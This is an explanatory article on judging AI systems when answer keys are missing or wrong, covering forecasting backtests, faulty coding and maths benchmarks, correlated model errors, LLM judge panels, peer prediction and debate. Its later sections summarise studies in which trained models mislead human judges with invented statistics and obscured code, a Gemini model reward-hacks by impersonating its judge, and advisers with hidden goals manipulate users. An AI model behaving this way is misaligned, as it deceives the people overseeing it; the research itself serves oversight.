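In summer 2026, the gap between the professionals and the ten best bots was so small that two equally good teams would produce one at least as large about 94% of the time. All 274 bots together scored −12.08, so the judge still has to know which ones to trust. The professionals also took the top four individual places.

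A bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other bots came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer had spent under 150 hours on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and Telling the Future describes such wins as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head contests. The best AI systems appear to be about as good as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months, but there is no clear evidence yet that they are better.

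### Answers that leak into the past

Waiting even a few months is slow for developers, so many test their systems on past events instead. In such a backtest, the system is supposed to use only information from before the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and outside research, warns that this is hard to ensure. A model may have seen the outcome in training, and telling it to pretend otherwise does not work well. A search engine may also misdate an article written after the event and return it.

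Small leaks can matter because the claimed advantages are small. In one backtest that the review criticises, an AI system scored 0.0934 on 177 questions and a human crowd scored 0.0952. If the system otherwise forecast as well as the crowd, knowing the answers to about three typical questions would account for the whole difference. Another system scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111. Leaks on under 3% of questions could explain that difference. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results, but this doesn't prove that leaks produced the advantage, because a leaked result may not reveal the answer.

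One reason the review gave for distrusting all claims that AI had matched superforecasters was that professionals had, until then, won every Metaculus comparison by a large margin. That reason no longer holds after the spring and summer results, but the review's warning about backtests still applies. Backtests depend on hiding an answer that already exists, a problem that live questions and consistency checks avoid.

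### Forecasts that may never get a clear answer

Good results over a few months are limited evidence about forecasts for 2050, and they may not carry over to other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a given party won an election.

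Questions about causes are harder still, because only one party wins an election and nobody sees what would have happened if another had won. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to address this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the result. This provides a ground truth that history doesn't, but only for a world much simpler than the real one.

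Forecasters with a good overall record can also be weak in a particular field. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance in summer 2026 that AI would solve one of the Clay Institute's prize problems that year. If the Riemann proof counts, that forecast has a Brier score of (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But the same forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, and it is unclear whether these errors are independent or share a cause.

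Forecasts can also change the events they predict. If a government acts on a warning and prevents a famine, the warning will look like a mistake. Fluri and colleagues note that their checks do not handle such cases, because the right probability depends on how people respond to the forecast.

Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions about events up to 2028. Researchers can score a system on the checks now and compare the result with the system's Brier score once the outcomes are known.

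## Grading when the answer key is missing or wrong

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but most other tests of AI systems rely on an answer key written in advance, and a program marks every answer that doesn't match it as wrong. As systems make fewer real mistakes, mistakes in the key account for a growing share of the answers marked wrong.

### Tests that rejected correct code

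SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used from August 2024 to measure how well their models write software. Each problem comes from a real issue in an open-source project. The model reads the issue report, changes the code, and succeeds if the new code passes tests it has not seen, which serve as the answer key. OpenAI tried to make sure the tests were fair by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

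The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tests were at fault. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138 problems.

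The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138 problems, was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. For example, one problem was to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, so they rejected any solution that used another name. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't include. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs at once and the tests covered all three, but the description included only one, so models often fixed that bug correctly and still failed.

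About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. If no correct solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, barely above the best model's score.

But GPT-5.2 passed the tests for 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem didn't explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems. Some models therefore failed the tests despite understanding the problem, and some that passed had already seen the solution.

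OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks among 731, while human engineers found 249. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that weak tests could accept an incomplete fix, which could inflate models' scores.

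The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% of them are sound, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed or remembered unstated requirements, or weak tests may have accepted incomplete code, and the score doesn't show which.

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. Mathematicians wrote the problems and reviewed each other's work. Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the results, Epoch published a new version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath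 Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, so that 338 remained in the set.

The 2024 estimate came from a random sample, but it was probably too low because the reviewers missed most of the errors. If 42% of the problems were already faulty, the reviewers found about one error in eight. They may have done better, because the set of problems changed after 2024 and some of the later corrections may have been minor. The earlier audit calculation for OpenAI's manuscripts allowed for reviewers who miss 30% of faulty papers, but FrontierMath suggests that even experts can miss far more.

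FrontierMath's wrong answers mostly made models look weaker than they were. The correct answers are usually large numbers or complicated expressions, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right, so a model would rarely match a wrong key unless it made the same mistake as the problem's author. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The old key was therefore still useful for comparing models.

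If several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, someone should recheck the key. But the models could all have made the same mistake, so the judge needs to know how strong their agreement is as evidence.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

People who write answer keys can make mistakes, so the judge can treat the key as one rater among several. Under the right conditions, the judge can calculate each rater's accuracy using only how often the raters agree. This method compares answers from different raters, unlike the consistency checks on forecasts, which compared a single system's answers with each other.

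Statisticians developed methods for medicine that estimate error rates without an answer key, because doctors and diagnostic tests make mistakes and the patient's true condition may be unknown. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several doctors who assess the same patients. It starts with a guess about each patient's condition, such as the majority opinion, and uses it to estimate how often each doctor is wrong. It then revises the guess by giving more weight to the more accurate doctors, and repeats. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two diagnostic tests are enough to estimate the error rates of both if doctors use them on two groups of patients and the disease is more common in one group than in the other.

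The simplest example has three raters who answer many yes/no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". If two raters make errors independently, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. With accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, their rate of agreement is

*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

This becomes simpler on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. Let *e* = 2*a* − 1 for each rater. Then

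2 × agreement − 1 = *e*₁*e*₂

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are

*e*₁*e*₂ = 0.48, *e*₁*e*₃ = 0.32, *e*₂*e*₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only rater 1:

*e*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So *e*₁ is 0.8, which means rater 1 is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two, so they are right 80% and 70% of the time. The judge has calculated the accuracy of all three raters without knowing any of the answers.

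The method needs more questions than ordinary grading. With 1,000 questions, the estimate for rater 1 would typically be off by two or three percentage points. An answer key would give the same precision with about 150 questions.

The calculation also depends on three assumptions. Most of the raters must do better than chance, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%. They must also be about as good at recognising a "yes" as a "no". Three raters who always answered "yes" would agree every time and appear perfect, even if "yes" were correct only half the time. Above all, their errors must be independent.

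If a judge only wants to rank systems, one mediocre reference rater may be enough. Rater 3 is right only 70% of the time but still ranks the other two correctly, agreeing more often with rater 1 than with rater 2. In *Poor-Supervised Evaluation for SuperLLM via Mutual Consistency*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that agreement with a reference model measures a system's true ability if the two make independent predictions and the number of questions is unlimited. They acknowledge that neither people nor language models meet these conditions well enough. They therefore use all the models as references for each other and repeatedly adjust each one's weight, much as Dawid and Skene did with doctors.

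### What happens when raters share errors

Suppose raters 2 and 3 learned from the same textbook, which contains some mistakes. They are still right 80% and 70% of the time, but they are now both wrong on 12% of the questions, instead of the 6% that independent errors would give. Their agreement rises from 62% to 74%, and the same calculation now gives very different results.

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if raters 2 and 3 share errors |
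|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 78% |

The best rater now appears no better than the worst, because it disagrees with two raters that share mistakes. The judge would have no warning of this, since the new estimates fit the three agreement rates perfectly. Using rater 3 as a reference would also mislead the judge, because rater 3 now agrees more often with rater 2 than with rater 1.

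A fourth rater would let the judge test the assumption that the raters err independently. Four raters form six pairs, so the judge has six agreement rates from which to estimate four accuracies, and those rates may be inconsistent if two of the raters share errors. But the test can fail if all four share the same misconceptions. The method in effect looks for a hidden set of answers that explains why the raters agree, and if they all learned from the same faulty textbook, those answers may be the textbook's.

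### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

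Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They used a measure that corrects for the agreement that accurate models would reach anyway. For yes/no questions, and ignoring the models' confidence, it is

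(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement assumes independent errors. Raters 2 and 3 from the example would score (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.32. Independent raters would score 0.

Wrong answer keys could explain part of why more accurate models appear to share more errors. Suppose two models make independent errors on a four-option test, and 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, roughly the rate that Besiroglu and colleagues described as comparable to other major benchmarks. If both models are truly right 60% of the time, they give the same answer in about 37% of the cases where the key marks both wrong, close to the one-third expected by chance. If both are right 95% of the time, that figure rises to about 91%, because most of their shared "errors" are correct answers that the key rejects.

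*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 questions in a benchmark of about 12,000, and that on some of those questions every model chose the same answer. Someone would have to check the questions to find out whether the models shared a misconception or the key was wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides better evidence of genuinely shared errors. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the models' errors were independent, voting should have helped a great deal. Fifteen independent raters who are each right on 70% of yes/no questions would reach 95% by majority vote. A faulty key is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the best model would have had to match the key's mistakes while most of the others did not. When models got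 a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

The models may share errors because they learned from the same material, or because some mistakes are easy for anyone to make. Either way, their votes are not independent, so the cause makes little difference to a judge who counts votes.

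### How many opinions a panel is worth

Companies often use language models to judge the answers of other models, and some use panels of several judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten such judges had an average correlation of 0.21, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated. This sounds small, but it made the ten judges worth only about 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same result. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

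*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges, which here is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind would soon stop helping. Even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five independent ones, because the formula approaches 1/*r*. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even worse result in its title.

Ignoring these shared errors can lead to false conclusions. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis treated the judges as independent.

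A judge can also favour systems that make the same errors it does. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to decide, without an answer key, whether answers from 39 models were right. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Llama 51%. Models more similar to the judge still tended to get higher marks after the researchers corrected for each model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Judges also underrated stronger models, whose correct answers they rejected when their own were wrong, just as the expert in the first section would give a perfect system only 90%.

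A judge might try to avoid this by combining very different systems. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which models from several families, with an average accuracy of 72%, outvote one another's mistakes and answer correctly. A group with an average accuracy of 81% gets the same question wrong because most of its members are GPT models that share a misconception. But very different systems can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of an AI judge from a separate class.

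The most reliable remedy is to collect some trusted answers and measure the shared errors directly, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. A small set can be enough. With 200 trusted answers, raters 2 and 3 would both be wrong about 24 times, compared with about 12 if their errors were independent, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. As with sandwiching, though, the result may not carry over to questions without known answers, where the models could still share a misconception.

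### When the model may be better than its graders

People often grade a model against human labels even when the model may be more accurate than the people who wrote them. Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, developed a theory for estimating the accuracy of both the model and the human annotators when nobody has the true answers. They tested it on artificial tasks with known answers, then applied it to published results on language tasks. They concluded that, under their assumptions, several models had very probably surpassed the human annotators.

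The agreement formula shows that a model that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other must be more accurate than they are, provided that all the errors are independent. Suppose two equally accurate people agree on 68% of yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, *e*² = 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36, so *e* is 0.6 and each person is right 80% of the time. If a model agrees with each of them 74% of the time, its *e* is (2 × 0.74 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.8, so it is right 90% of the time.

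This condition is doubtful for models that learned from human labels. A model that is right only 80% of the time could also reach 74% agreement by copying some of the people's mistakes, and the calculation would wrongly put its accuracy at 90%. If the people share errors with each other but not with the model, the calculation overrates the people and underrates the model. Showing that a model is superhuman therefore requires evidence about shared errors as well as a high rate of agreement.

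### Experts who can only rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* relies on partial labels, which only rule out an option. For example, a cardiologist may be certain that an illness isn't heart disease.

For each question, the researcher picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that field whether it is correct. If the specialist says yes, the researcher knows the answer. If not, that option is eliminated, and a model that answered correctly cannot have chosen it. On a question with four options, a model that answered incorrectly has a one-in-three chance of having chosen the eliminated option, because the researcher was equally likely to ask about any of the three wrong options.

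If the model chose the eliminated option on 10% of these questions, it must have been wrong on about three times as many, or 30%. Its accuracy is therefore 70%. For *K* options, if *q* is the share of questions on which the model avoided the eliminated option, the estimate is

accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

which gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The calculation estimates overall accuracy without showing which of the other answers are wrong.

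Partial labels contain less information than full ones, so the researcher needs more of them. To match the precision of *n* full answers, the number required is

*n* × (1 + (*K* − 2)/accuracy)

For a model with 70% accuracy, a researcher needs about 386 partial labels to match the precision of 100 full answers when questions have four options, and about 1,240 when they have ten. If the researcher also has some full answers, combining the two gives a better estimate than using either alone.

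The options must be chosen at random. If specialists chose which option to rule out, they might pick the most obviously wrong one. A competent model would almost never select that option, so its estimated accuracy would be close to 100% even if it often selected more plausible wrong answers.

The specialists must also be very reliable, because the formula multiplies their errors. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, but the eliminated option is actually correct on 2% of the questions that have one. The model then chooses the eliminated option on about 3.5% of those questions instead of 1.7%, and its estimated accuracy falls to 89%. As with the coding tests, the better the model, the larger the share of its apparent errors that are really the specialists' mistakes.

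### What disagreement can prove on its own

The methods so far all rely on assumptions about errors. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, asks what a judge can conclude without such assumptions. Two experts who disagree about a question cannot both be right, but if they agree on everything, the judge cannot rule out any result, since both may be right every time or wrong every time.

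Even without an answer key, disagreement between raters sets a minimum on their errors. If two raters disagree on 20% of the questions, at least one of them is wrong on each of those, so one of them must be wrong on at least 10% of all the questions. Human experts disagree about 20% of the time on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders compare answers from two chatbots. If every comparison there has a right answer, some experts must be wrong on about 10% or more.

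Corrada-Emmanuel uses this logic to build alarms. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let all the graders reach it. One of his examples uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. The benchmark's creators and GPT-4 gave the following verdicts on them.

| Grader | First chatbot better | Second chatbot better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators of MT-Bench | 5 | 10 | 10 |
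| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose the user requires each grader to recognise at least 70% of the cases in every column. GPT-4 preferred the first chatbot four times, so the first chatbot can have been truly better in at most five cases. GPT-4 called three ties, so there can have been at most four real ones. The creators preferred the second chatbot ten times, so it can have been better in at most 14 cases. These limits add up to 23 comparisons, but there were 25, so at least one of the graders must have failed the requirement, whatever the right answers are.

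*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) explains that the argument holds even if the graders share errors, because it covers every possible pattern of mistakes. But the alarm has the same limits as the consistency checks on forecasts. It doesn't show which grader is wrong, and two models with the same misconceptions would never set it off.

### Asking raters to predict each other

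A majority can be wrong even when one person knows the answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate this with a puzzle in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3 until it returns to its starting point. How many times does it turn? Most people would say three, because the larger circle's circumference is three times as long. The correct answer is four, because travelling around the larger circle adds one more turn. The question appeared on the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance exam, and the official answer was wrong.

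Qiu and colleagues suggest asking people for their own answer and a prediction of someone else's. Someone who knows that the answer is four can probably guess that others will say three, while someone who believes it is three will expect others to agree. If Alice correctly predicts Bob's answer but Bob does not predict hers, the method treats Alice as the greater expert. This is a form of peer prediction, which economists and computer scientists had already studied as a way to evaluate answers that nobody can check.

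The method relies on the idea that a person with more information can work out what a less informed person would think, but not the other way round. Qiu and colleagues say the method can be proven to work under strong assumptions: participants must answer honestly, start from the same beliefs and draw the right conclusions from whatever they learn. Real people and models do not meet these conditions. For example, a crank who is sure that the circle turns seven times, and who knows that everyone else says three, would predict Bob's answer, but Bob would not predict his. The method would then rank the crank above Bob, just as it would the person who answered four.

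Dishonest participants could exploit the method. A model rewarded for predicting others while being hard to predict could predict honestly and answer the actual question at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore propose a version in which two participants, Alice and Bob, give only their answers. A third participant, Carol, reads Alice's answer and uses it to predict Bob's. Alice's reward depends on how much her answer helped Carol, and Carol's depends on how accurately she predicts. If Alice and Bob both know something that Carol does not, Alice benefits from revealing it.

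This version has its own weaknesses. If only Alice knows a fact, revealing it will not help Carol predict Bob, so Alice has no reason to mention it. The participants could also agree on false answers that make each other easy to predict. Qiu and colleagues suggest using large and varied groups, perhaps with people as well as models, so that Alice can never be sure she is the only one who knows a fact. Such groups would also make collusion harder. They describe these remedies as heuristics, not robust solutions.

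A varied group helps only if its members have learned different things. If every model had learned from the same source that the circle turns three times, they would all give that answer and correctly predict that the others would too, so peer prediction would not reveal the mistake.

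## Questions about a text the judge has not read

Someone who has not read a story cannot tell whether an AI system's answer about it is right, however good a reader they are. Researchers use this situation to study the effect of a judge's lack of context separately from a lack of skill. They give the system a long text but show the judge only a question about it and the system's output. The experimenters have the correct answer because other people have read the text carefully.

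Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a test with 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts of up to 6,000 words, most of them fiction. One question is about what a character called Russell fears most, and the options are being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, or living forever. All four sound plausible to anyone who hasn't read the story.

To make the answer key for *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid writers to read a whole text and write questions about it. Three or five other people then read the text without a time limit and answered the questions. The researchers kept a question only if a majority chose the same answer and considered the question clear, which removed about 12% of the questions. They also gave five people 40 seconds each to search the text. On half of the questions, most of these people chose a wrong answer, so skimming is often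 not enough.

When new readers answered a sample of 367 questions, their majority vote matched the answer key 93.5% of the time. Some mismatches may come from mistakes in the key, but they are too few to explain the large differences between judges in these experiments.

The best model in 2021 answered 55.4% of QuALITY's questions correctly. A system described in *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024) reached about 87%. QuALITY is no longer a hard test of AI reading, but this makes it more suitable for studying judges, because the system knows more about the text than they do. Some experiments hide the text from the judge completely. Others show it for a few minutes, though reading it would take 15 to 30.

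### Training a model on human approval

Developers often train models to produce answers that people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the people who judge the answers. They reduced each QuALITY question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. A small language model chose an option and wrote an argument for it.

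The researchers trained one version of the model on predicted human verdicts about such arguments. They trained another on the predicted preferences of people who vote on chatbot answers on a public website. They also trained a model to write programs. They had too few human verdicts on programs, so they rewarded this model when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward was a reasonable substitute for human approval because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

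The researchers then asked people to judge answers each model gave before and after training, without telling them which were which. For the reading questions, 35 experienced readers had the text but only three minutes per question. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

| Task and training signal | Judges' error rate before | After | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
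|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted verdicts on arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False acceptances rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, while the models' actual accuracy barely improved. After the first kind of training, the judges did worse than chance.

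This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Suppose it writes half of its wrong answers in a muddled style that judges accept 30% of the time, and half in a polished style that they accept 70% of the time. Judges accept 50% of its wrong answers overall. Training makes the polished style more common because judges accept it more often. Once the model uses it for 90% of its wrong answers, judges accept 66% of them, even though the model is wrong as often as before.

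The changes Wen and colleagues found fit this explanation. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which judges noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one answer about academic publishing, it supported the wrong option with made-up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests. For one problem, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

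Careless judging does not explain the results. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the task, made more errors after the training. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correct answers instead of on approval. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

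The models were small even for 2024, and the readers might have done better with enough time to finish the text. But developers' spot checks might not reveal the problem, because the developers could be misled in the same way. The researchers also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these models it did little better than guessing.

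In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) later found a similar effect with an AI judge. They trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model accepted its answers. The trained model's reward kept rising after its accuracy started to fall. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A person would probably notice a fake verdict in the middle of an answer, so the weaknesses that training exploits depend on the judge.

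### Questioning the system

Judges can do better if they question the system as well as read its answer. Bowman and colleagues tried this in the first sandwiching experiment. They gave people five minutes to answer each QuALITY question, with access to the text and a chat assistant. A separate group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, where they often lacked knowledge rather than time. All questions had four answer options.

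| Who answered | QuALITY | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| Person with the model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 93.5% | 90.0% |

People working with the assistant did better than either did alone. On QuALITY, they asked it for a quotation that supported its answer and then looked for it in the text. Even without a quotation, they could search for a distinctive word from the assistant's answer. This let them check a passage in seconds, when finding it unaided could have meant reading the whole story. On MMLU, they started a fresh conversation, asked whether each option was true, and looked for contradictions, much like the consistency checks on forecasts.

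The experiment was small and made the task easier than real oversight. The researchers excluded the best participant from each group of five because these two had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. The design requires participants who know less than the model, but the exclusion also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help. The remaining participants learned the right answer after every question, so they could see which strategies worked. But their accuracy hardly improved between the first and second halves, so this feedback may not have mattered much.

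The assistant also made people more confident, sometimes more than their accuracy justified. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with its help, but they were right only 75% of the time. Even among group votes with the maximum confidence of 99%, 19% were wrong on MMLU and 12% were wrong on QuALITY.

People who do not know what to ask could have a second model watch the conversation. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Wardens* with 120 people, who made decisions such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. Half of their AI advisers had a hidden goal, for example to sell a fund with high fees. These advisers succeeded 65.4% of the time, but only 30.4% when a less capable model read the conversation and privately warned the person. The warnings also made people less likely to follow honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points.

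Whether such a warden is worth using depends on how many advisers are manipulative. If the share is *m* and both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the warden prevents more bad decisions than it causes only if

35*m* > 8.6(1 − *m*)

This requires *m* to be above about 20%. But the study did not find every lost success harmful. In one scenario, people who became suspicious of an honest coding assistant often offered it the specific files it needed instead of access to a whole folder.

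### Two systems argue about the same story

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which an AI system does the questioning. Two systems, often copies of the same model, defend different answers and reply to each other, and a judge decides who wins. Developers could then use the judge's decisions to train the model.

The idea is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an opponent can check them. If one system claims that Russell fears living forever, its interpretation must fit the whole story, so its opponent needs only one passage that contradicts it. The judge can use a short quotation without reading the story if a person or program confirms that it is genuine. A quotation can still be misleading out of context, but the other system can quote the sentences around it.

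Julian Michael and colleagues tested this with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the hidden text. They chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after "consultancy", in which a single adviser argued for an assigned answer that was right half the time.

Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. These large improvements reflect both the information the debates gave judges about the story and the presence of an opponent to challenge each claim. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. But in an experiment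 with a single adviser, reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate.

Consultancy can understate how useful a single adviser would be, however. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that consultancy can force an adviser to defend an answer it would not have chosen. An adviser free to choose might be right 90% of the time, and a judge who always believed it would be right just as often, which is better than judges did in either debate experiment. Debate is most useful when the judge does not know how often the adviser is right, or when training could teach the adviser to mislead.

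Kenton and colleagues note that earlier debates on QuALITY with only one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

### Debate when nothing is hidden

Debaters who have read a hidden text can give the judge facts the judge could not otherwise get. If the judge can already see all the evidence, debaters can offer only reasoning, which the judge has to be able to follow. A method that helps judges who have not read the text may therefore fail to help judges who lack the skill to assess the answer.

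*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), also led by Zachary Kenton, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. On tasks without a hidden text, weak model judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the questions directly. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that debate had helped partly by finding evidence rather than by improving judgment.

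Elasky and colleagues then studied when debate helps. In their version, one model solves a programming or logic problem, and a second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with a version without the critic, for five pairs of models. They scored the decisions with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

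| Model that solves and criticises | Judge | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points, within chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points, within chance |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, the critic could supply an input on which a program failed, and the judge could work through it. False acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections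 instead of checking them.

The size of the gap in general ability did not predict the result. In the last pair, the larger model solved 65.2% of the programming problems alone and the judge solved 52.0%, but this advantage did not make the larger model a better critic. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five pairs, the explanation is still a hypothesis. Further replies after the first criticism made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique, which uses less computation, may be enough.

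### People as judges of recent debates

The largest recent experiment with human judges also gave them no text to read. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each question had one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three short turns.

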